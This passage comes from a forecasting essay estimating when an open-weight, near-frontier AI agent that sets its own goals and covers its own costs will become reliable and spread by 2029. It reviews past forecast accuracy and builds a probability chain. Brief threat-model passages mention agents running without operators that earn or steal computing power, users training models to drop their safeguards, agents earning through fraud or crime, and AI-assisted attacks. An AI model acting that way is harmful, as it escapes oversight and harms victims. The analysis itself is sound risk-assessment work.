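Hosting has nevertheless become a large business. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That is more than OpenRouter's daily traffic three months later.

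Most of this use is of cheap models, not the most capable ones. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7 put one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, with 77.8 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro came seventh with 5 trillion, equal to about 2% of the platform's volume in late November. Many jobs don't need a near-frontier agent, so publishing one would not by itself make everyone use it.

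Companies are interested in open models but have trouble putting them into production. More than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on Hugging Face. In Mozilla's survey of over 950 developers, 79% of those building AI features used open models, but only 51% of teams using them had reached production, compared with 63% of teams using closed models, according to nocode.tech. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the survey report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The lower production rate for open models is more credible because it goes against Mozilla's interests.

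OpenClaw shows how fast an agent can spread when it is easy to install. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025, and it attracted little attention until a post on Hacker News in late January. Within a few days it had millions of installations, according to *Agents Unleashed*, and some hobbyists bought separate computers to run it all day. But OpenClaw usually calls a closed model. An agent that also needed a $28,800-a-month server would spread more slowly, unless hosts offered the model cheaply, in which case OpenClaw's users could switch to it by changing a setting.

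### Why a release cannot be undone

Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy that keeps working without the developer's permission, updates or a connection to the developer. The developer can delete the original page but not the copies on other people's disks. Kimi K3's files fit on a single 2 TB drive and take about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second. Storing the model is therefore far cheaper than running it, and people can keep copies until the hardware to run it becomes affordable.

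Individuals and small groups also compress, adapt and redistribute models, according to Hugging Face, which counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. A website that removed every exact copy of a dangerous model would still have to find the altered copies, whose files no longer match the original. Some users train models to drop their safeguards, so a developer can't rely on an agent to keep behaving well after its release.

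Use of any one model does decline, however. Hugging Face cites research finding that interest in an open model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, because users move on to newer ones. Copies of older models are likely to remain permanently, but most agents running at any given time are likely to use recent models.

### What still limits spread

Hosts are the easiest place to apply pressure. They can close accounts, refuse certain uses and keep records, and a government could order those in its own country to drop a model. Such an order would most affect ordinary users, who depend on hosts. It would have less effect on people who rent chips and run the model themselves, and none on people who own their chips. Many customers could also move to a host in another country, since one marketplace alone has more than a hundred hosts.

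Chip supply would limit a flood of agents much more than it would limit the strict version's 1,000 operators. If each operator had one B300 server, 1,000 operators would need 8,000 chips, a tiny part of the millions that Nvidia sells each year, while a million operators would need 8 million. Computing is already scarce, so a self-funding agent would have to outbid other buyers for chips. Mantell and Stewart reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described chip demand as exceeding supply.

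Costs are falling, but more slowly than some figures suggest. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November 2026. 凤凰网科技 reports that 28% of the drop came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% from the reuse of stored input, so the prices of many individual models fell by much less than 84%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) avoids this problem by tracking the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance, which it found falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 in December 2026 would cost $10 to $40 two years later. Part of that saving comes from smaller models that reach the same level, and by then those models would be well behind the frontier.

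Licences matter least, because criminals can ignore them.

### Use by attackers

Attackers have already adopted open-weight models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software, originally made for testing an organisation's own defences, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

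This is good evidence that people with harmful aims will run such agents soon after they become useful. It is weaker evidence about open weights in particular, because the agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and showed no new abilities. Attackers would have a stronger reason to run an agent that could do more, even if they had to pay to rent a server.

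### The chance of wide spread

If a near-frontier model that works reliably for long stretches is published, there is about a 99% chance that at least ten independent parties will run it. The loose version requires only that at least ten do.

The chance of meeting the strict version's threshold of 1,000 operators depends on whether a host's customers count as operators. If they do, the chance is about 95%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5 trillion tokens a week correspond to 58 million average-sized agentic requests, which very likely came from at least 1,000 customers. If operators must run the weights on hardware they own or rent themselves, the chance is perhaps 80%. Enough organisations could afford to do this, but most would find a host cheaper, and a model published late in 2029 would have little time to spread before the deadline.

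Counting customers seems reasonable if hosts in several countries offer the model, because no single order could then cut them all off. A forecaster who has to answer before anyone settles the counting rule could use 90%.

It is much less certain that thousands of agents will be running without a responsible operator by the same deadline. The chance is perhaps 50%. People often abandon software, but an abandoned agent stops when its account runs out of money, unless it can earn or steal enough computing power to keep running.

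## How have comparable forecasts turned out?

Many of the estimates so far extend a trend or rely on judgment, as earlier forecasts did. Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks more often than they overestimated it. Their forecasts of practical use have been less accurate, with large errors in both directions. The boldest predictions about the open-weight lag were wrong.

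### Benchmark scores in 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well agents would do on three benchmarks the following January. They first used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which summarises how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. They then used the rating to predict its benchmark score:

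rating = a × date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from CAISI's formula, and a, b, c and d are constants fitted to past results. In tests on older benchmarks, the method's typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates.

At about the same time, 421 people forecast the best scores of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the actual results.

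| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% or 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% or 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, human experts = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Where Pimpale and colleagues give two figures, the lower assumes a simple scaffold and the higher assumes the best one available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

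Even Pimpale and colleagues' higher forecast for hacking was 16 points too low. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, but agents did so about a year earlier. Both forecasts were probably too cautious because nearly all the data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

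SWE-Bench Verified was the exception. *AI 2027* also overestimated it, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The forecasts may have been too high because forecasters expected scores to keep rising quickly near the top of the scale. In Epoch AI's own tests, 13% of the problems had never been solved by any model.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project also checked the other predictions in *AI 2027*, the scenario it created. It found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the project's model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve the project had originally published, which contained an error.

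### Time horizons in 2026

In late 2025, when METR's longest measured 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, its staff answered an informal poll about the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours, assuming METR still reported a comparable figure. Only 10 people answered one question and 12 the other. Early in 2026, bettors on the play-money prediction market Manifold gave similar probabilities of 71% and 23% in *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*.

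AI has apparently passed both the 16-hour and 32-hour thresholds, because Faisal's report suggests that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. The poll implied a median forecast of slightly over 20 hours, so the staff's median was too low by nearly a factor of two, even though a reader had objected that it was far above the trend. The 32-hour result is less certain, because the margin of error that ErnestScribbler found extends down to 17 hours. METR also changed its tasks twice after the poll.

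Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026, with a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. A 40-hour horizon is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess.

The January forecast was low mainly because Cotra relied on a long-run trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, the trend since 2019 pointed to about 16 hours after a year, the trend since 2024 to 43, and the trend in 2025 alone to 54. Both recent trends came closer to 40 hours than the long-run trend did, and Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

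Forecasts of the 80% horizon were also too low. Bettors on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* forecast whether METR would measure a horizon of at least three hours at 80% success during 2026. The probability rose from 59% to 86%, and one bettor thought METR might stop reporting the figure. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8.

That result came three days before the end of a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 7.5 hours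 by then.

The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. GPT-6 Astra may already do this, since the estimates of its 80% horizon given earlier range from 3 to 13 hours.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. The central run of its model that had looked accurate at the end of 2025 implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Even 13 hours is more than three doublings short of that. The model assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last, and such a curve can look much like an ordinary exponential for a year before it rises noticeably faster.

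Forecasters have also changed their minds too much after single results. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025) correctly treated this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s published curve, which showed four hours by the end of the year. But in October, a reader in the same discussion took another modest result as a sign that growth would soon level off. Within five months, the 50% horizon had risen from about two hours to about twelve.

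A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar reversal. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported that two successive generations of models had exceeded expectations.

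### Practical use

AutoGPT was an early agent that ran a language model in a loop and often got stuck. Manifold's market *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* stood at 20% at one point and 17% near the deadline. Its creator would settle it by personally trying agents and considering how widely people used them. Late in the year, the creator leaned towards settling it at 50% or 75%, because new reasoning models could correct themselves without going off course. Another participant objected that these models gave a single answer instead of working independently for long periods. The participant added that their own team had not found the coding agent Devin useful.

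It is therefore hard to say whether 17% was a bad forecast. Bettors may have been right that few people would rely on agents for everyday work, but lost money because the market's creator gave more weight to the agents' underlying ability. The 35% in *The Agentic Clusterfuck* is hard to judge for the same reason.

A stricter Manifold question, *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024), resolved NO. It required an agent to operate the Manifold website within 30 minutes while the question's creator, blindfolded, directed it by voice alone.

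Forecasters also expected harm from agents too soon. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023), 43 people estimated in May and June 2023 when someone would first report that an agent like AutoGPT had caused significant real-world harm. Their median was May 2024, with a 75% chance of a report by mid-January 2025. The question was still open in mid-2025.

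But the AI Digest's respondents underestimated one practical measure, revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

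Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. This is the best direct evidence that people forecast benchmark scores better than practical outcomes, though it covers only two practical questions. The revenue result is also weak evidence about whether agents can support themselves, because AI companies earn money from models that people find useful, even if no agent ever runs a profitable business.

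### Expert panels

The largest older test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the 38 questions with known answers. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
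| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. But both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but still did not clearly beat that rule.

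A more recent panel also underestimated AI in mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and the panel's figure for 2030 was 20% (Aigazine, *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*). Fourteen months after the survey, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

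Commentators who publish yearly predictions have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasts were made without probabilities, so we can't tell whether 48% is good, because a forecaster can get a high score by predicting only what is nearly certain.

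### The open-weight lag

People have both underestimated and overestimated open-weight models. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that they would fade as the leading laboratories pulled ahead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's major predictions and rated only this one clearly wrong. The State of AI Report correctly predicted the rapid rise of open reasoning models.

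Dickson's 2025 estimate of about a year also looks too long, since most of the 2026 estimates are three to ten months. The comparison isn't exact, because Dickson counted from when laboratories had a model, which may be months before they released it.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), a half-joking post from June 2026, made the opposite error. It drew a line through open-weight models' lag behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since summer 2024, and the line reached zero on about December 3. On that date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

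Dborin had already explained why the line was misleading. Across 18 benchmarks from the same firm, the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. Because the headline index gave coding a lot of weight, a change in one skill looked like a trend in general ability.

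A simplified example shows why such a trend has to stop. Suppose coding makes up half of an index, and the index's lag is the average of the lag on coding and the lag on everything else. Over two years, the coding lag falls from 15 months to 1.5, while the lag on everything else grows from four months to six. The average falls from 9.5 months to 3.75, and a straight line through those points reaches zero about 16 months later. But if open-weight models caught up completely on coding and stayed six months behind on everything else, the average lag would still be three months.

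Dborin's straight line, if extended past December 2026, would also have put open-weight models ahead of closed ones by a growing margin. That could happen, for example if closed developers withheld their best models, but the trend alone is not enough reason to expect it. Over this period, a forecaster would have done better to assume that the average lag would stay the same.

### How much the record can support

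The surprises in this record are related. Language models improved faster than expected and raised all four AI scores in the 2022 tournament together, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four. If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). Reasoning models probably also raised scores on several of the 2025 benchmarks together.

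The forecasters are also not fully independent. Cotra now works at METR and came third in the AI Digest's survey, and many of the others read the same charts and newsletters. People are more likely to look back at forecasts that were striking or badly wrong, and some forecasters graded their own. One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since events with a 29% chance should happen nearly three times in ten.

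The time-horizon forecasts suggest that an error of about one doubling in either direction, or 3.6 months of recent progress, is normal for a forecast made about a year ahead. For the end of 2026, the METR staff's median was nearly one doubling too low, Cotra's first median was 0.7 doublings too low, and Cotra's revised guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high.

For the end of 2029, the error will probably be larger. A typical error after three years would be about 1.7 doublings (√3), or six months of progress, if each year's error were independent, and three doublings, or eleven months, if forecasters made the same mistake every year. These margins apply to benchmark tasks. Forecasts of whether an agent can choose its own goals and earn enough to cover its costs need wider margins, because there is almost no record to base them on.

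## How do the parts combine into one probability?

The strict version of the forecast has about a 27% chance of coming true by the end of 2029, using middle estimates for its four conditions. More pessimistic or optimistic estimates give chances from 8% to 54%, and the biggest source of disagreement is whether a reliable agent could also earn enough to cover its costs. One calculation estimates when an open-weight agent will be reliable enough, and a second combines that estimate with the other three conditions.

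### Projecting a date

The number of times the time horizon has to double is:

doublings = log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time gives the number of months until a closed model reaches the target. Adding the lag between closed and open-weight models gives the number of months until an open-weight model reaches it.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. The target is 40 hours, which is 5.3 doublings away. Those doublings would take 23 months at 131 days each, the pace METR (2026) found for models since 2023, or 37 months at the seven-month pace measured since 2019. Closed models would then reach the target between January 2028 and March 2029. If open-weight models lag by 4 months on the first date and 10 months on the second, they would reach it between May 2028 and January 2030.

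Newer figures imply earlier dates. Estimates of GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon in September 2026 run from 3 to 13 hours, and 8 hours is a reasonable middle value. The best horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a model released in April. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 8 hours by September. Naam's comparison with real work gives similar figures. Faisal reports that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, or about 9 hours and 6 hours. Naam's estimate for the best model from any company on September 1 was 26.7 hours.

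The table shows when an open-weight model would reach 40 hours from each starting point, with a lag of six months.

| 80% horizon in September 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours | 0.6 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 8 hours | 2.3 | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| 3 hours | 3.7 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| 16 minutes (real work at OpenAI) | 7.2 | May 2029 | June 2031 |

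On benchmark tasks, every date falls before the end of 2029. On real work, the agent arrives in time only at the faster pace.

The last row also assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some support, finding that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software but were growing at similar rates. But it also found that self-driving was improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, and at that rate 7.2 doublings would take 12 years. OpenAI's own figures suggest that performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks. However, Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so if ordinary work is similar, the first doubling from 16 minutes could come quickly.

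Requiring 99% reliability instead of 80% would push the expected date back by well over a year. On the half-life model, an agent that completes 99% of 40-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. That is 4.5 doublings beyond the 80% target. If the 80% horizon starts at 8 hours, the expected date for an open-weight agent moves from November 2027 to March 2029 at the faster pace, and from July 2028 to February 2031 at the slower one. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% target is nearly nine doublings beyond the 80% one, and the date is mid-2030 even at the faster pace. METR expects 99% horizons to grow about as fast as those at lower success rates, but it doesn't measure them, so these dates are much less certain than those for 80%.

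### From one date to a range of dates

A single date leaves out the uncertainty in each input, so a simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of dates that fall before the deadline is an estimate of the probability.

A smaller version fits in a spreadsheet. Give each input five equally likely values:

- **Starting horizon:** 3, 5, 8, 12 or 24 hours
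- **Doubling time:** 2.6, 3.5, 4.3, 5.3 or 7 months
- **Lag:** 3.5, 5, 6, 7.5 or 10 months

The range of starting horizons is slightly wider than the factor of 2.3 in either direction that ErnestScribbler found. Across the 125 combinations, the median date for an open-weight agent is January 2028, and the middle 80% of dates run from June 2027 to November 2028. The latest date is September 2029, so every combination meets the deadline. Five values leave out the extremes, so a probability of about 97% is more sensible than 100%.

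The estimate for ordinary work uses the same calculation but divides each starting horizon by 32, which is close to Naam's ratio for OpenAI. The median date becomes November 2029, the middle 80% of dates run from October 2028 to June 2031, and 70 of the 125 combinations (56%) meet the deadline. If doublings also take twice as long on ordinary work as on benchmarks, only six combinations (5%) meet it.

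The next table shows how far the date moves when one input goes from its most favourable to its least favourable value while the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input | Benchmark tasks | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 13 months | 13 months |
| Doubling time | 10 months | 32 months |
| Lag | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |

The doubling time matters much more for ordinary work than for benchmark tasks because more doublings are left. Switching from benchmark tasks to ordinary work moves the date by about 21 months, more than changing any of the three inputs does on benchmark tasks. The lag has the smallest effect on the date, although it could exceed the strict version's separate six-month limit.

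This exercise treats the inputs as unrelated and each doubling time as fixed. More elaborate models include the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions two, the AI Futures Model and a METR researcher's simplified version of it. The simplified version forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

### Faster or slower progress

The best evidence for faster progress is that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates AI has helped Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the interval around this estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

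*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more work researchers must be getting done if models are improving twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

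If this feedback compounds, simple extrapolation puts AI far beyond human ability within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. The evidence for it is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump followed by milder acceleration would mean less future progress than a lasting doubling of the rate.

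Faster progress at closed laboratories may not bring the open-weight agent any closer. Suppose the best closed model has an 8-hour horizon, horizons double every 4.3 months, and open-weight models are six months behind. Closed models then reach 40 hours after 10 months and open-weight models after 16. If only the closed laboratories double their speed, their models reach 40 hours after five months, but open-weight models still take 16. The lag on long tasks grows to 11 months, and if the lag in general ability grew in the same way, the open-weight agent would miss the strict version's six-month limit. Acceleration makes the strict version more likely only if open-weight developers also speed up.

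The main argument for a slowdown comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which predicts that the doubling time will return to seven months once spending on reinforcement learning can no longer grow so quickly. Commenters on the paper said that growth in the 80% horizon already seemed to have slowed, and that some METR staff suspected noise in the 50% figures. A slowdown in the 80% horizon would matter a lot, because the strict version uses it. But METR's 80% estimate rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026, about one doubling every three months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the rate is rough, but it shows no slowdown.

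The same post argues that growth in spending on chips cannot last much beyond 2030, because it would then cost trillions of dollars. That limit would come too late to affect this forecast much. Even an immediate return to seven-month doublings would delay an open-weight agent that is reliable on benchmark tasks by only about eight months, from November 2027 to July 2028. The same slowdown would delay one that is reliable on ordinary work until well past the deadline. The arguments for a slowdown therefore matter much more if the forecast is mainly about ordinary work.

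### The chain of conditions

The strict version comes true only if all four conditions hold:

P(all four) = P(release) × P(reliable | release) × P(pays | release, reliable) × P(spreads | release, reliable, pays)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The inputs below are illustrations based on the evidence, not measurements. The last column shows how the result changes when one input moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

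| Condition | Low | Middle | High | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier weights keep coming out | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 22–30% |
| An open-weight agent becomes reliable | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 19–33% |
| Its goal-setting pays | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 16–37% |
| It spreads widely | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 24–28% |
| All four | 8% | 27% | 54% | |

**Release.** The chance that China bans open-weight releases or delays them for a long time is about 10 to 15% a year, and releases have to continue only until a reliable agent is out. If that takes about 15 months, as the median for benchmark tasks suggests, the chance that releases continue long enough is about 0.85. If it takes until late 2029, as the median for ordinary work suggests, the chance is close to 0.7. The high value, 0.95, requires a yearly risk of only about 4%. The middle value gives little weight to the possibility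 that open-weight models keep coming out but fall more than six months behind, so anyone who expects that would need a lower value.

**Reliability.** The 125 combinations gave 97% on benchmark tasks, 56% on ordinary work that improves at the same pace, and 5% on ordinary work that improves half as fast. Because it is unclear which case would decide the question, I weighted them 50%, 35% and 15%. This gives 69%, which rounds to the middle value of 0.7. Readers who expect the test to resemble paid work may prefer the low value, and those who expect it to resemble METR's tasks may prefer the high one.

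**Goal-setting** is the least certain input. All 22 real-money attempts in 2026 lost money, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. But the attempts lasted only three days, and an agent that can complete 80% of week-long tasks would be considerably more capable than the ones that failed. It would also have until the end of 2029 to succeed, and criminal income counts. These considerations seem roughly balanced, so the middle value is 0.5. A forecaster who expects agents' judgment to improve slowly might choose 0.3, and one who thinks agents will easily make money from fraud might choose 0.7.

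The chance is about 95% if a hosting company's customers count as operators and 80% if they don't. The middle value allows for either rule.

The low and high results assume that all four inputs are wrong in the same direction. If their errors were unrelated, a more typical range would be about 14 to 40%. But some of the errors are probably related, which would make the true range wider. For example, someone who underestimates how quickly agents become reliable is likely to underestimate their business sense too.

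The same method gives the loose version a much higher probability. Open-weight agents may already meet its reliability condition, a twelve-month lag is easy to stay within, and ten operators are easy to find. The main doubt is whether the agent can cover its computing costs when a person chooses the business and may correct the plan every week. Agents do this well in simulation but have struggled with real customers. A 0.8 chance that they can do it by the end of 2029 seems fair, which makes the combined probability 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 75%.

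### Linked conditions

The formula is correct only if each probability really does assume the earlier conditions. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the chance of reliability is 0.95 and the chance that goal-setting pays is 0.6. With slow progress, they are 0.45 and 0.3. The averages are 0.7 and 0.45, and someone who multiplied them would put the chance of both at 31.5%. The correct figure is the average of the two cases:

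½ × (0.95 × 0.6) + ½ × (0.45 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

Learning that an agent is reliable makes fast progress more likely and raises the chance that the agent's goal-setting is worthwhile from 45% to 50%. Ignoring this link would lower the probability for the full chain from 27% to 24%.

Other links work the opposite way. A more capable agent is likely to be better at hacking, which could prompt Beijing to stop its release. The definition of reliability also affects the next input, the chance that the agent covers its costs. That chance might be 40% for an agent that has passed only benchmark tests and 65% for one that has proved reliable at ordinary work. The chance of meeting both conditions is then 39% on the benchmark definition (0.97 × 0.4) and 36% on the stricter one (0.56 × 0.65). The stricter definition lowers the chance of reliability, but the higher chance of covering costs offsets most of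 that loss. Keeping the second input at 0.5 in both cases would greatly exaggerate how much the definition matters.

### Too many steps

Multiplication can also make almost any event look unlikely. Suppose we split the third condition into five steps: finding customers, delivering the work, getting paid, keeping accounts open and sticking to the goal. A cautious forecaster might give each step 80%, which sounds generous, but the product is only 33%. Each step would need 87% to bring the product back to 50%.

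Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. Six stages at 50% each would leave a chance below 2%, but Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that Silver probably judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have used the view he would hold after watching Trump win for months. Even people who know to make this adjustment tend to adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised.

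People also avoid probabilities near 100%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have rejected the 90% as too high, even though the market's 75% depended on a probability that high.

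Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, arguing that listing the steps makes people think about what has to go right and helps them avoid the over-optimism common in planning. Two failures are also too few to condemn the method. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, with fairly good results.

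Kaufman is right that two examples prove little, but a business can measure how many visitors complete each step, and nobody can do that for an event that hasn't happened before. For this forecast, a few broad steps seem better than many narrow ones. It also helps to turn the chain around and look at how the forecast fails. With the middle inputs, the failures divide as follows:

- 15%: near-frontier releases stop too early
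- 25%: releases continue, but no open-weight agent becomes reliable enough
- 30%: an agent is reliable but can't cover its costs
- 3%: an agent pays its way but doesn't spread widely enough

If 30% seems too high a chance that an agent can finish a week's work but cannot make money even through crime, the third input should be higher.

### Other routes to the same outcome

The chain covers only one route, in which developers keep publishing their models and one of those models turns out to be good enough. Someone could also steal the weights of a closed model and post them online, which would make a near-frontier model public before open-weight developers catch up. A theft would not meet the condition if the thief kept the weights private.

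A leak would make a difference only in the roughly 40% of cases in which releases stop or no published model becomes reliable. If the chance of a reliable model leaking in those cases is 5%, a guess with no good data behind it, the total rises by about one percentage point. Even a 20% chance would add less than four points. American developers could also stay within six months of the frontier after a Chinese ban, and a 20% chance of that would add about one more point. With both routes included, the middle estimate is about 29%.

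## How should the estimate be stated and revised?

A probability is only useful if other people can tell what event it refers to, check it later and see why it changed. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* gives a probability of 35% but leaves the event and deadline vague. A better statement would specify an observable event, a date and the main assumptions, and give a separate probability of serious harm. The forecaster can then revise the estimate by asking how much more likely each new piece of evidence is if the event will happen by the deadline than if it won't.

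### Why words are not enough

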